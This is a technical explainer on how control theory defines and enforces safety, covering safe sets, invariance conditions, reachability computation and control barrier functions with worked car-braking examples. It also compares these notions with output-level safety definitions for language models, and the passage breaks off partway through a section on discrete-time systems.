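# Safe sets, shields and invariance: what control theory means by safety and how far it applies to language models

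## States, actions and the meaning of "safe"

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to steer systems that change over time, such as cars, aircraft and power plants. In control theory, a designer specifies which conditions count as failure (a collision, for example), and the system is safe if its inputs can be chosen so that no failure ever happens. Engineers have several ways to enforce this or get close to it. Control barrier functions correct each input while the system runs, shields block inputs that would break a formally written rule, and constrained decision processes limit the expected amount of harm.

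Developers of language models (programs trained to produce text, which increasingly also operate other software as "agents") also talk about safety, but they often use the word differently, to mean that the model's text is acceptable. Some of the mathematics is similar, but whether any of the guarantees carry over depends on what each field means by a state, an action and a failure. The example of a car heading for a wall is enough to define these terms.

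### A car and a wall

The car is *d* metres from the wall and approaches it at *v* metres per second. Its brakes can take off at most *b* metres per second of speed in each second. The pair (*d*, *v*) is the **state**: the information that, together with the next action, determines what can happen next. Distance alone would not do, because of two cars 30 m from the wall one may be able to stop and the other not. The **action** *a* is the deceleration that the driver asks for, anything up to *b*, with negative values for the throttle. The **dynamics** is the rule that gives the next state from the present state and action. While the car is moving, it is

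$$\dot d = -v, \qquad \dot v = -a, \qquad a \le b,$$

where the dot means "rate of change of".

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on devices that override an unsafe controller, describes systems in two general forms. In the notation used here, they are $\dot s = F(s,a)$ for systems that change continuously and $s^+ = F(s,a)$ for systems that move in steps, where $s^+$ is the state one step later. A language model moves in steps, so the second form applies to it. The car fits either form. If *a* stays constant for one second, the speed falls by *a* and the distance by *v* − *a*/2.

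The sequence of states and actions that a system passes through is its **trajectory**. Here are the states of two trajectories, both starting at 20 m/s with the driver braking as hard as possible at *b* = 5 m/s²:

| Seconds of full braking | Car that starts 30 m away | Car that starts 45 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 m, 20 m/s | 45 m, 20 m/s |
| 1 | 12.5 m, 15 m/s | 27.5 m, 15 m/s |
| 2 | 0 m, 10 m/s | 15 m, 10 m/s |
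| 3 | crashed | 7.5 m, 5 m/s |
| 4 | crashed | 5 m, at rest |

The nearer car reaches the wall after two seconds, still moving at 10 m/s. No other choice would have prevented the crash, since braking more gently would only make the car hit the wall sooner and faster.

### Constraint set and safe set

At the start of that table, neither car has crashed, so both are in the **constraint set**, the states in which no failure has yet occurred. In this example, those are the states with *d* ≥ 0. The **safe set** is smaller and contains only the states in the constraint set from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever.

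For the car it takes one line to work out. Full braking from speed *v* lasts *v*/*b* seconds, at an average speed of *v*/2, so the car needs *v*²/2*b* metres to stop. The safe set is therefore

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b} \quad \text{when } v > 0,$$

and *d* ≥ 0 when the car is standing still or backing away. (Hobbs and colleagues give the same boundary for brakes of strength 1; the version here only rescales it.) At 20 m/s with *b* = 5 the car needs 40 m. At 30 m it has not crashed and cannot avoid crashing. To be safe at that distance it would have to be doing about 17.3 m/s or less.

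Roboticists call the states in between "inevitable collision states", a term that the paper *Inevitable collision states* extends to moving as well as fixed obstacles. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, points out that this region grows quickly with speed, since a car going twice as fast needs four times the distance to stop. The region exists because of momentum. It vanishes at a standstill, and in systems that stop as soon as nothing pushes them, the constraint set and the safe set are the same. The collision need not be only seconds away, though. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave of winding corridors. If it cannot avoid an eventual collision there, the region includes every state inside the cave and every state outside from which the pilot can no longer avoid entering.

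The distinction matters in practice because a safety device must act before the constraint is violated. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had to act while a pull-up could still work, which depended on the aircraft's speed and attitude as well as its height.

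From any state in the safe set, some sequence of actions avoids violating the constraint, but the controller may not take those actions. A driver 45 m from the wall who keeps a foot on the throttle will soon leave the safe set and then violate the constraint. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat safety as a property of a system together with its controller. A set is **forward invariant** under a given controller if a trajectory that starts in the set never leaves it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counts any set as safe if it lies within the constraint set and, from each of its states, some sequence of actions keeps the system in the set. Many sets can meet this definition, some of them cautious, and the safe set as defined above is the largest. It is hard to compute for anything much more complicated than a car on a straight line.

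The literature uses "safe set" for both the constraint set and the safe set as defined here, so a reader needs to check which one a paper means. Hobbs and colleagues and Wang and colleagues keep the two terms apart, as above. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, call the constraint set the "safe set", and call the part of it from which a particular emergency manoeuvre succeeds the "implicit safe set". In their terms, the doomed car at 30 m is in the safe set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, first call a set "safe" and then ask when a controller can keep the system in it. When they consider limited brakes and engines, they introduce a separate "allowable set" and look for a safe set inside it.

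### Safety as a rule with finite violations

Computer science has an older definition. Ames and colleagues trace the notion of safety to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), although they date the mathematics of invariant sets to the 1940s. Lamport studied programs that run several processes at once, whose steps can occur in too many different orders to test them all. He divided the properties one has to prove about such a program into two kinds. A **safety property** is a statement that something will not happen, and a **liveness property** is a statement that something must happen.

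In Lamport's first example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one. To prove it, Lamport attached a condition to each point in the program. He checked that the conditions hold at the start and that no single step leads from a state that meets them to a state that does not. This is the same forward invariance as in the car example, applied to a program. His example of liveness is that a program given correct input eventually terminates.

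Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. They treat an execution σ as an infinite sequence of states and a property *P* as a set of such sequences, the ones that obey the rule. *P* is a safety property if

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first *i* states of σ and β is any infinite continuation. In words: if an execution breaks the rule, then by some finite point it has broken it for good, and nothing that follows can repair it. An initial stretch of that kind is a **bad prefix**. Take mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must never be in a reserved section of code together. The bad prefix ends at the moment when both are in.

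A liveness property, by contrast, can still be satisfied by some continuation of any finite execution, so no finite observation can show a violation. For example, a program that has run for a million steps without finishing has not yet violated "it eventually finishes". Most things people want from a program combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows how to find these two properties when the original is given as a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts or rejects infinite sequences.

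For the car, "never hit the wall" is a safety property and "eventually park within a metre of the wall" is a liveness property. A car that never moves satisfies the first perfectly. (Adding a deadline changes the classification: "park within a metre of the wall in the next minute" is a safety property, because the violation is plain once the minute is up.)

The two definitions of safety do not quite line up, and the reason is easy to miss. Alpern and Schneider's β ranges over all sequences of states, including sequences that no car could follow. So a history that ends 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s is not a bad prefix of "never hit the wall". On paper, the next state could be a standstill. Only the dynamics excludes that. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026), which deals with rules about how events may follow one another in time, puts the dynamics in. Its failure set contains every finite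 history from which no choice of actions can still satisfy the rule:

$$\mathcal F = \{\, s_{0:k} : \max_{a_{k:\infty}} \rho(s_{0:\infty}) < 0 \,\},$$

where ρ is a score that is negative when a trajectory breaks the rule. By this standard the car's history has failed as soon as the car is out of the safe set, two seconds before the crash in the table. The safe set is what remains of a safety property once one takes into account what the system can physically do.

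### The output-level definition

A third definition dispenses with trajectories. A language model receives a prompt *x* and returns an output *y*. For each prompt, let *S*(*x*) be the set of permitted outputs. On an **output-level safety definition** the model is safe if

$$\text{for every prompt } x, \quad y \in S(x).$$

Most models choose their words partly at random, so *y* must stand for every output the model might give to *x*. A weaker version requires only that the probability of an output outside *S*(*x*) stay below some small number. Whether an output counts as safe depends on the prompt unless *S*(*x*) is the same for every prompt. Refusal tests and content filters typically use this kind of definition.

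In Alpern and Schneider's terms, this is a safety property of the simplest kind. If a model's history is treated as a sequence of prompts and outputs, a bad prefix ends at the first output outside the set permitted for its prompt. Checking an output requires no memory of earlier exchanges beyond what the prompt contains.

In control terms, a language model is the controller and its output is an action that changes the state of the world, though the word "output" suggests an end result. A reader may act on the text of an answer, and a computer executes a command. An output-level rule therefore constrains actions rather than states. An equivalent rule for the car would be "never press the throttle more than halfway", and the car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s can obey that rule and still hit the wall.

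Control theory does end up with sets of permitted actions. In a state *s* of a system that moves in steps, the actions that keep it safe are

$$A(s) = \{\, a : F(s,a) \text{ is in the safe set} \,\}.$$

This has the same form as *S*(*x*), which is probably why the two kinds of safety look so similar. But to calculate *A*(*s*), one starts with the failure, works back through the dynamics to the safe set, and then uses that set to determine which actions are allowed. With *S*(*x*), somebody writes the set down directly or trains a classifier to recognise it. The two would agree if the prompt contained the whole state and whoever chose *S*(*x*) had worked out where each output leads, but the output-level definition requires neither.

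Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that can send e-mails and make bank transfers for its user. Ray defines safety by bad prefixes, as above, except that the sequences consist of the agent's actions. One rule caps the total transferred to any one recipient within a day. Suppose the cap is 1,000 and the assistant makes three transfers of 400 to the same recipient in one day. The third transfer breaks the rule, though all three commands can be identical. A check that keeps a running total can therefore detect the violation, but one that uses only the latest request and the command that answers it cannot. The running total is part of the state, even though the rule restricts only actions.

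### Four assumptions behind the guarantee

A proof that the car will never hit the wall depends on four assumptions. First, the state is known, meaning that whatever chooses or checks the action has the true distance and speed at that moment. Second, the dynamics are known and fixed. If rain cuts the braking deceleration *b* from 5 to 3 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 40 m to 67 m, and a car that was safe at 45 m no longer is. Third, a safe fallback, here braking fully and then standing still, is always available and leads to no failure from anywhere in the safe set. Fourth, the constraint can be checked at each step using only the present state and the proposed action, for example by testing whether the distance *d* will still be at least *v*²/2*b* afterwards, so there is no need to search through every possible future.

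## Invariant sets: which states can be kept safe

We can't try every endless sequence of actions to find out whether a state belongs to the safe set. Given a candidate set, it is enough to check what happens at its edge. Without a candidate, we can often compute the set by elimination.

### Nagumo's condition at the boundary

Take first a system without inputs, in which the present state alone fixes what happens next: $\dot s = F(s)$. Let *h* be a smooth function of the state and let *C* be the set where *h*(*s*) ≥ 0. A trajectory that leaves *C* has to pass through a point where *h* = 0, and it cannot get across if *h* never decreases there. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 that this is all one has to check:

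$$C \text{ is forward invariant} \;\Leftrightarrow\; \dot h(s) = \nabla h(s)\cdot F(s) \ge 0 \;\text{ wherever } h(s)=0.$$

Here ∇*h* is the gradient, the list of rates at which *h* changes with each state variable, and $\dot h$ is the rate at which *h* changes along the trajectory. The condition does not apply in the interior of *C*. Ames and colleagues recount that Bony and Brezis rediscovered the result around 1970, and that engineers verifying systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches seem to have done so again in the 2000s.

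The theorem holds only if the gradient of *h* is nowhere zero on the boundary. *Characterizing Safety*, by Konda, Ames and Coogan, gives a counterexample. A point moves along the number line at $\dot x = -1$, and *h* = *x*³, so *C* is the set *x* ≥ 0. At *x* = 0 the rate of change of *h* is 3*x*² · (−1) = 0, which passes the test, but the point still leaves the set. The problem is the choice of *h*, since *h* = *x* describes the same set and gives −1, which correctly fails the test. A set with corners may have no smooth *h*, so Wang and colleagues state a version for any closed set. It requires the velocity at each boundary point to lie in the "tangent cone", which roughly means that it points into the set or runs along its edge.

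The condition can also fail to guarantee invariance when an equation has more than one solution from the same starting point. Suppose $\dot x = -\sqrt{|x|}$ and *h* = *x*. At zero the velocity is zero, so the condition holds, and one solution starting there stays there forever. But *x* = −*t*²/4 solves the same equation from the same starting point, and it leaves the set at once. Konda and colleagues call a set "weakly" invariant when at least one solution stays inside and invariant when all of them do. Control theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that *F* is Lipschitz continuous in the state (the difference between the velocities at two states is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states), which leaves only one solution from each starting point.

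### Adding a choice of action

When a controller can choose an action, the condition weakens. At every boundary state, *some* available action must keep *h* from decreasing:

$$\text{for every } s \text{ with } h(s)=0 \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } \nabla h(s)\cdot F(s,a) \ge 0.$$

A set is **controlled invariant** if suitable actions can always keep the system inside it, starting from any state in the set. Unlike forward invariance, this requires only that a suitable controller exists.

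We can apply this test to the car from the previous section, starting with the constraint set itself, so *h* = *d*. Then $\dot h = -v$, which doesn't depend on the action. At the wall (*d* = 0), the test therefore fails for any positive speed, whatever the driver does, so the constraint set is not controlled invariant.

To find a set that is, look for an edge along which the hardest possible braking is only just enough. Under full braking $\dot d = -v$ and $\dot v = -b$, so as the car slows down, its distance changes with its speed at the rate

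$$\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{\mathrm{d}v} = \frac{-v}{-b} = \frac{v}{b}.$$

Exactly one such path ends at a standstill at the wall, and integrating from *v* = 0, *d* = 0 gives the stopping distance found earlier, *d* = *v*²/(2*b*). Now put *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) for a car moving towards the wall. Along any trajectory

$$\dot h = -v + \frac{v}{b}\,a = -v\left(1-\frac{a}{b}\right).$$

This is zero when *a* = *b* and negative when the braking is gentler. The set *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*) therefore passes the test, and on its edge only full braking passes.

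At 20 m/s with *b* = 5 m/s², the edge is at 400/10 = 40 m. A car that starts there and brakes fully is 22.5 m from the wall after one second, doing 15 m/s, and its stopping distance is then 15²/10 = 22.5 m. It is at 10 m and 10 m/s after two seconds, at 2.5 m and 5 m/s after three, and stopped at the wall after four, so it stays on the edge throughout. If the driver instead brakes at 4 m/s² for the first second, the car is at 22 m and 16 m/s. It now needs 25.6 m to stop, so it will hit the wall even if the driver brakes fully from then on.

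Nagumo's condition shows that a controller can hold the car in this set, but not that the set is the largest possible. It is the largest because a car that starts outside it, with negative *h*, cannot avoid hitting the wall. Full braking keeps *h* constant, so *h* is still negative when the car reaches *d* = 0. There *h* = −*v*²/(2*b*), so the car is still moving. Gentler braking makes *h* fall further.

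Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory treats the same question much more generally. It gives each state a set of possible velocities, one for each available action. The "viability kernel" is the largest set of states from which at least one of the resulting trajectories stays inside the constraints forever. This is the same as the safe set defined here. Ames and colleagues credit the theory with the step from invariant to controlled invariant sets. Blanchini's survey *Set invariance in control* (1999) connects invariant sets with stability and with the design of controllers under constraints.

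### Finding the set by elimination

We found the candidate set for the car with calculus. A more mechanical method comes from work on systems that move in steps and are subject to disturbances. Such a system follows $s^+ = F(s,a,w)$, where *w* stands for wind, friction or anything else the controller does not choose. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, looked for feedback rules guaranteed to keep the state in a given region despite the disturbances. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, extended the problem from a limited number of steps to all future time. He assumed that the controller knows the present state and that the disturbance can take any value in a given set, with no probabilities assigned. The state has to stay in the region for all of those values.

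The algorithm is short:

1. Let *Z* be the constraint set.
2. Delete from *Z* every state from which no action is sure to lead back into *Z*, whatever the disturbance does.
3. If step 2 deleted anything, repeat it with the smaller *Z*. Otherwise stop.

In symbols, step 2 replaces *Z* by

$$R(Z) = \{\, s \in Z : \text{there is an } a \text{ such that } F(s,a,w)\in Z \text{ for all } w \,\},$$

and the algorithm stops at a fixed point, a set with *R*(*Z*) = *Z*.

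As an example worked by hand, suppose a man is in a rowing boat somewhere upstream of a waterfall. At each step he either rows against the current or drifts. In two places, where he ends up after rowing depends on the strength of the current.

| State | Rowing leads to | Drifting leads to | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | dock | upper river | never |
| Upper river | dock | bend | never |
| Bend | bend or narrows | narrows | round 3 |
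| Narrows | dock or rapids | rapids | round 2 |
| Rapids | waterfall | waterfall | round 1 |
| Waterfall | (failure) | (failure) | outside from the start |

Round 1 removes the rapids, because both actions there lead over the fall. Round 2 removes the narrows, because drifting from there leads to the rapids and rowing may too. Round 3 removes the bend, because from there the man cannot be sure of staying out of the narrows. Round 4 removes nothing, because rowing from the upper river always reaches the dock. The safe set is the dock and the upper river.

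The algorithm deletes the bend even though it looks safe. No action there leads directly to the waterfall or even to the rapids, and with luck a strong rower could stay there for a very long time. Checking only one or two steps ahead would not reveal the danger. Whether the bend is deleted also depends on what we assume about the current. If rowing always succeeded, the man could stay at the bend forever and get from the narrows to the dock, so the algorithm would delete only the rapids.

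Bertsekas proved that a controller can keep the state in a set *Z* forever if and only if *R*(*Z*) = *Z*, and that the largest such subset of the constraint set contains every other one. He also proved that if a rule that changes with time works, so does a fixed rule that depends only on the present state. The procedure also gives the actions permitted in each state, and the controller can choose among them to pursue other aims. For example, the man must row on the upper river but can do as he likes at the dock.

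With finitely many states, the procedure has to stop, since each round deletes at least one of them. With infinitely many, it may go on forever, and some states that survive every round may still be unsafe. Bertsekas gives an example on the number line, but a simpler one is a room that opens onto infinitely many corridors. Corridor 1 leads to failure after one step, corridor 2 after two steps, and so on. The room survives every round because, for any fixed number of steps, some corridor is longer, yet every corridor ends in failure. Bertsekas showed that all the surviving states are safe if the sets of safe state-action pairs are compact, which in ordinary space means closed and bounded.

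The sets can also become too complicated to write down. For linear systems with ellipsoidal limits on the actions and disturbances, Bertsekas therefore looked for ellipsoids in which a simple linear rule can hold the state. They exist whenever the system can be stabilised at all, and a standard matrix recursion finds them. Such an ellipsoid is usually smaller than the true safe set, which is the price of being able to compute it. (Shields run the same kind of elimination on a game derived from a logical rule.)

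### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Elimination classifies each state as safe or doomed. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also gives each state a number that measures how close to failure the system will come from there in the worst case. Let ℓ(*s*) be the margin to failure, negative in failed states and non-negative in the constraint set. For the car, ℓ is the distance *d*. The **value** *V*(*s*) is the smallest margin on the trajectory from *s* when the controller acts to maximize that smallest margin and an opponent chooses the disturbances to minimize it.

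Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, write this as a recursion that runs backwards from a final step *K*, where $V_K = \ell$:

$$V_k(s) = \min\Big(\ell(s),\; \max_{a}\,\min_{w}\, V_{k+1}\big(F(s,a,w)\big)\Big).$$

The opponent chooses *w* after seeing *a*, so the result covers the worst case. One pass of this recursion removes the same states as one round of elimination, but also keeps the margins. After *K* passes, the states with *V* ≥ 0 are those from which the controller can avoid failure for *K* steps. Wang and colleagues note that for many systems the values converge as the horizon grows, because a controller that has had enough time to steer out of danger rarely benefits from more. In the limit, and without disturbances, the states with *V* ≥ 0 form the largest safe set, and its edge is where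 *V* = 0.

For the car, the value is the *h* found above: *V* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) when it is moving towards the wall. From 45 m at 20 m/s the value is 5, the number of metres left when the car has stopped. From 30 m at the same speed it is −10, if the equations continue past the wall. The opponent's move represents rain. If the opponent can set the braking limit anywhere between 3 and 5 m/s², it always picks 3, and the value at 45 m drops to −21.7.

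In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

$$\min\Big\{\ell(s)-V(s,t),\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{a}\min_{w}\,\nabla V\cdot F(s,a,w)\Big\} = 0.$$

If the worst moment is now, *V* equals ℓ. If it lies ahead, *V* stays constant as long as the controller and the disturbance both act optimally. For the car without disturbances, the second term comes from the earlier expression −*v*(1 − *a*/*b*), which reaches its maximum of zero at full braking. The solution therefore also shows which action to take, namely the one that attains the maximum.

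### How many state variables a computer can handle

The usual method puts a grid over the state space, stores *V* at each grid point and works backwards in time. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) gives the size of the grid as *M*ⁿ points, for *n* variables with *M* points each. At 100 points per variable, the car on a straight road, which has two variables, needs 10,000 points. Six variables need 10¹² points, which take up 4 terabytes for a single copy of *V* at four bytes per point. Twelve variables, a common count for a small drone (position, orientation and their rates of change), need 10²⁴ points. The solution is still an approximation, because an exact one would need an infinitely fine grid.

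According to the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), grid computations typically handle no more than five or six variables and take seconds to minutes. Faster hardware helps only to a limited extent. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) wrote a solver for graphics processors that recomputes the unsafe region while the robot moves. A pursuit problem with four variables and 31 points for each took 16 milliseconds. With 51 points for each, it took 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times the interval between updates of a controller running 30 times a second. The larger grid had about seven times as many points but took about fourteen times as long, because a finer grid also requires shorter time steps. Weekly and Bayen describe a "4D ceiling" and say that they "only move the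 constants".

Some problems can be solved without a grid over the full state space. If a system splits into parts that hardly affect one another, one can solve the parts separately, and *HJ-Gauss* (2026) notes that the answer is exact when the links between the parts permit it. Hopf-type formulas compute *V* at a single state without any grid, but the same paper points out that they require a convexity that typical safety problems lack.

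Since about 2021, the more general alternative has been to train a neural network to approximate *V*. DeepReach, by Bansal and Tomlin, draws states at random and adjusts the network until the differential equation above nearly holds at them. The training needs no correct values of *V*, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains that its computational demands depend mainly on how complicated *V* is and much less on the number of variables. The original version worked on systems with up to ten variables, according to *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026). In work from 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues test networks on a 13-variable quadrotor and an artificial 40-variable system in *Contract2Reach*, and Feng and colleagues reach 80 variables.

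The 80 needs some care. That benchmark consists of one variable that nobody controls and 79 that the controller can steer, and it splits into simple parts, which is how the researchers know the true answer. It shows that the training does not break down with many variables, and rather less about an 80-variable machine whose parts are all entangled. On it, the network of Feng and colleagues wrongly passed about 2% of the states that should have failed. (The task there was to reach a target, so "failing" means never getting there.)

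For realistic vehicles, there is often no true answer to compare a network's output with. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) reports that computing values on a grid is already infeasible for a 10-variable quadrotor. The paper instead simulates flights from states that each network classified as safe and counts the collisions. Collision rates were 0.004% to 0.16% for the paper's own method, depending on the obstacles, and 0.10% to 13.2% for DeepReach trained from scratch on each scene.

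Low error rates of this kind can coexist with serious mistakes. Lee and colleagues compared four methods on the 40-variable system. A version of DeepReach that also trains on trajectories from a planner looked best, since only 0.25% of the states it labelled safe led to failure. Lee and colleagues then examined the edge of the predicted safe set in 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space. That version's predicted set had the wrong number of boundary curves in 72 slices and no boundary in 9. Their own method got the number wrong in 27 slices and always produced a boundary, although 3% of the states it labelled safe led to failure. Random sampling rarely finds states near the edge because they make up a tiny share of a 40-dimensional volume, but errors there matter most because that is where a safety device has to step in.

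A learned safe set can have a statistical guarantee. For a 13-variable quadrotor that has to fly through a gate, Feng and colleagues certified a region in which, with near certainty, at most 1% of starting states lead to a violation. The region covers only 3.65% of the state space, mainly because gravity makes a violation unavoidable from most randomly chosen starting states. They could not certify any region for the two older methods they tried. Their guarantee is still weaker than the algebraic one for the car, which shows that every state with *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*) is safe. A drone in the certified region may still start from one of the states that lead to a violation.

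Learned values can still be useful. Feng and colleagues also trained a network for a simulated racing car that takes an overhead image of 128 × 128 cells as input. When the network corrected a poorly tuned driver, the car had no collisions in 50 trials of 40 seconds each, including trials on tracks the network had not trained on. The uncorrected driver crashed in about half of its trials. This is strong evidence that the correction helps, though a car with a true crash rate of a few per cent could plausibly complete 50 trials without a collision.

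An engineer who cannot compute *V* can still prove safety using any controlled invariant set inside the constraint set, even one much smaller than the largest. Control barrier functions are one way to work with such a set.

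## Control barrier functions: correcting one action at a time

Nagumo's condition restricts the controller only at the edge of the set. A controller built on that condition alone can leave the driver free until the stopping distance has run out, and must then switch instantly from throttle to full braking. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, point out that such controllers are discontinuous and may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth at the edge. A **control barrier function** spreads the correction over the whole set. It is a function *h* of the state, non-negative on a safe set, with a limit on how fast *h* may fall. The limit tightens as *h* approaches zero.

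### From certificates to controllers

The idea grew out of barrier certificates, which Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, brought to safety verification in 2004. A barrier certificate is a function *B* of the state that is positive in every failed state and zero or negative in every state where the system might start. It must also satisfy

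$$\nabla B(s)\cdot F(s,w) \le 0 \quad \text{wherever } B(s)=0,$$

for every disturbance *w*, so that *B* cannot rise through zero. If such a function exists, no trajectory from a starting state reaches a failed one, and nobody has to compute the trajectories.

Suppose a car starts at least 45 m from the wall at no more than 20 m/s and always brakes fully. With *b* = 5 m/s², the function *B* = *v*²/(2*b*) − *d* is at most −5 at the start and stays constant until the car stops. Past the wall, *d* is negative and *B* is positive, so the car never passes the wall. The certificate proves that a finished design is safe, but it doesn't help choose an action because the braking is already fixed.

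The theorem as Prajna and Jadbabaie stated it has a gap. The counterexample from Konda and colleagues in the previous section, a point moving at $\dot x = -1$, meets all the theorem's conditions with *B* = −*x*³ and still goes from 1 to −1. (In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues remark that their 2017 theorem had also left the condition on the gradient unstated.) Prajna and Jadbabaie's paper also gives a stricter version, which requires $\dot B \le 0$ everywhere and so rules out this *B*. The functions that satisfy the stricter version form a convex set, which a computer can search efficiently. If the dynamics are polynomial, the search can run over polynomials *B* of a fixed degree, and the computation then grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, whereas a grid grows exponentially.

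Wieland and Allgöwer (2007), in *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions*, extended the certificate to systems with a controller. As Ames and colleagues summarise it, their condition requires some action with $\dot h \ge 0$. That is enough for safety but far too strict for the car, because *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) falls whenever the driver brakes less than fully. The condition prevents the car from using up any of its margin, however large, so a car rolling at walking pace a kilometre from the wall would have to brake as hard as it could.

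Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada relaxed this in their 2014 paper, *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*. They used a function *B* that goes to infinity at the edge of the set, such as 1/*h*, and let it grow as long as $\dot B \le \gamma/B$ for a positive constant γ. For *B* = 1/*h* this is the same as $\dot h \ge -\gamma h^3$, so *h* may drop quickly when it is large and hardly at all when it is small. They tested this on a cruise control that had to keep a gap of "half the speedometer" to the car in front, or 50 m at 100 km/h. The 2017 paper also developed a version that uses *h* directly. This avoids unbounded values, which are awkward for an onboard computer, and *h* is still defined if the system strays outside the set.

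### The condition

The modern form applies to systems in which the action enters linearly:

$$\dot s = f(s) + g(s)\,a .$$

Here *f* describes how the state changes when the action is zero, and *g* how the action alters that. (Most papers write *x* for the state and *u* for the action.) For the car, *f* = (−*v*, 0) and *g* = (0, −1). The function *h* is a control barrier function if in every state of the set some admissible action *a* satisfies

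$$\nabla h(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+g(s)\,a\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(s)\big),$$

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is to multiply *h* by a positive constant, also written α, and the examples below do that.

At the edge, where *h* = 0, this is Nagumo's condition again. Further in, *h* may fall, at a rate in proportion to what is left of it. If the controller always chooses an action that meets the condition, then

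$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t},$$

so a margin that starts positive stays positive forever. (The controller must also vary smoothly enough with the state, in the Lipschitz sense, for the trajectory to be unique.)

The extra freedom involves no loss of generality for sets that are closed and bounded. Ames and colleagues proved in 2017 that if some controller keeps the system in such a set, then *h* meets the condition for a suitable α. This can fail for unbounded sets, and they give an example in the plane. The car's set is unbounded, but its *h* still meets the condition, because full braking keeps *h* constant and is available in every state.

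### The filter that changes as little as possible

The condition leaves a range of actions open, and something has to pick one. The usual safety filter takes the action $a_{\text{prop}}$ proposed by a driver, a planner or a neural network and solves

$$\min_a \; \|a - a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h\cdot\big(f+g\,a\big) \ge -\alpha h .$$

If the proposal meets the condition, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest action that meets it. Because the condition is linear in *a*, finding that action is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve very fast. Ames and colleagues report in the 2017 paper that robots have run controllers of this type 200 to 1,000 times a second.

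With the rate of change found in the previous section, the condition for the car is −*v*(1 − *a*/*b*) ≥ −α*h*. Written for the acceleration *u* = −*a*, it becomes

$$u \;\le\; -b + \frac{b\,\alpha\,h}{v}.$$

Suppose the car is 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s, with *b* = 5 and α = 0.5, and the driver asks to accelerate at 1 m/s². The stopping distance is 40 m, so *h* = 20, and the limit is −5 + 5 · 0.5 · 20/20 = −2.5. The filter replaces the acceleration with braking at 2.5 m/s². If the driver keeps asking for the same acceleration and the filter keeps correcting it, the car moves like this:

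| Seconds | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Margin *h* (m) | Braking applied (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 41.4 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

After that, the car approaches the wall more and more slowly and never touches it. The braking peaks at about 3.9 m/s², below the maximum of 5 m/s².

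The constant α sets how early the filter steps in. At 20 m/s with α = 0.5, it starts to override this driver 88 m from the wall. With α = 2, it doesn't start until 52 m and then has to brake harder. As α grows, the rule approaches Nagumo's, which restricts the driver only at the edge of the safe set.

The permitted action closest to the intended one may be a poor choice in the long run. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, note that engineers call such corrections "myopic". A robot whose goal lies directly behind a round pillar can drive straight at the pillar, slow down as the filter corrects it, and stop there permanently. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* studies such resting points, which the filter itself creates. The robot satisfies the safety property but not the liveness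 property, because it never reaches its goal. Many controllers therefore include progress towards the goal in the same quadratic program, as a requirement that can be relaxed, unlike the safety condition.

### Systems that move in steps

For a system that moves in steps, $s^+ = F(s,a)$, the condition limits the fraction of the margin that one step may use up:

$$h\big(F(s,a)\big) \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,h(s), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1 .$$

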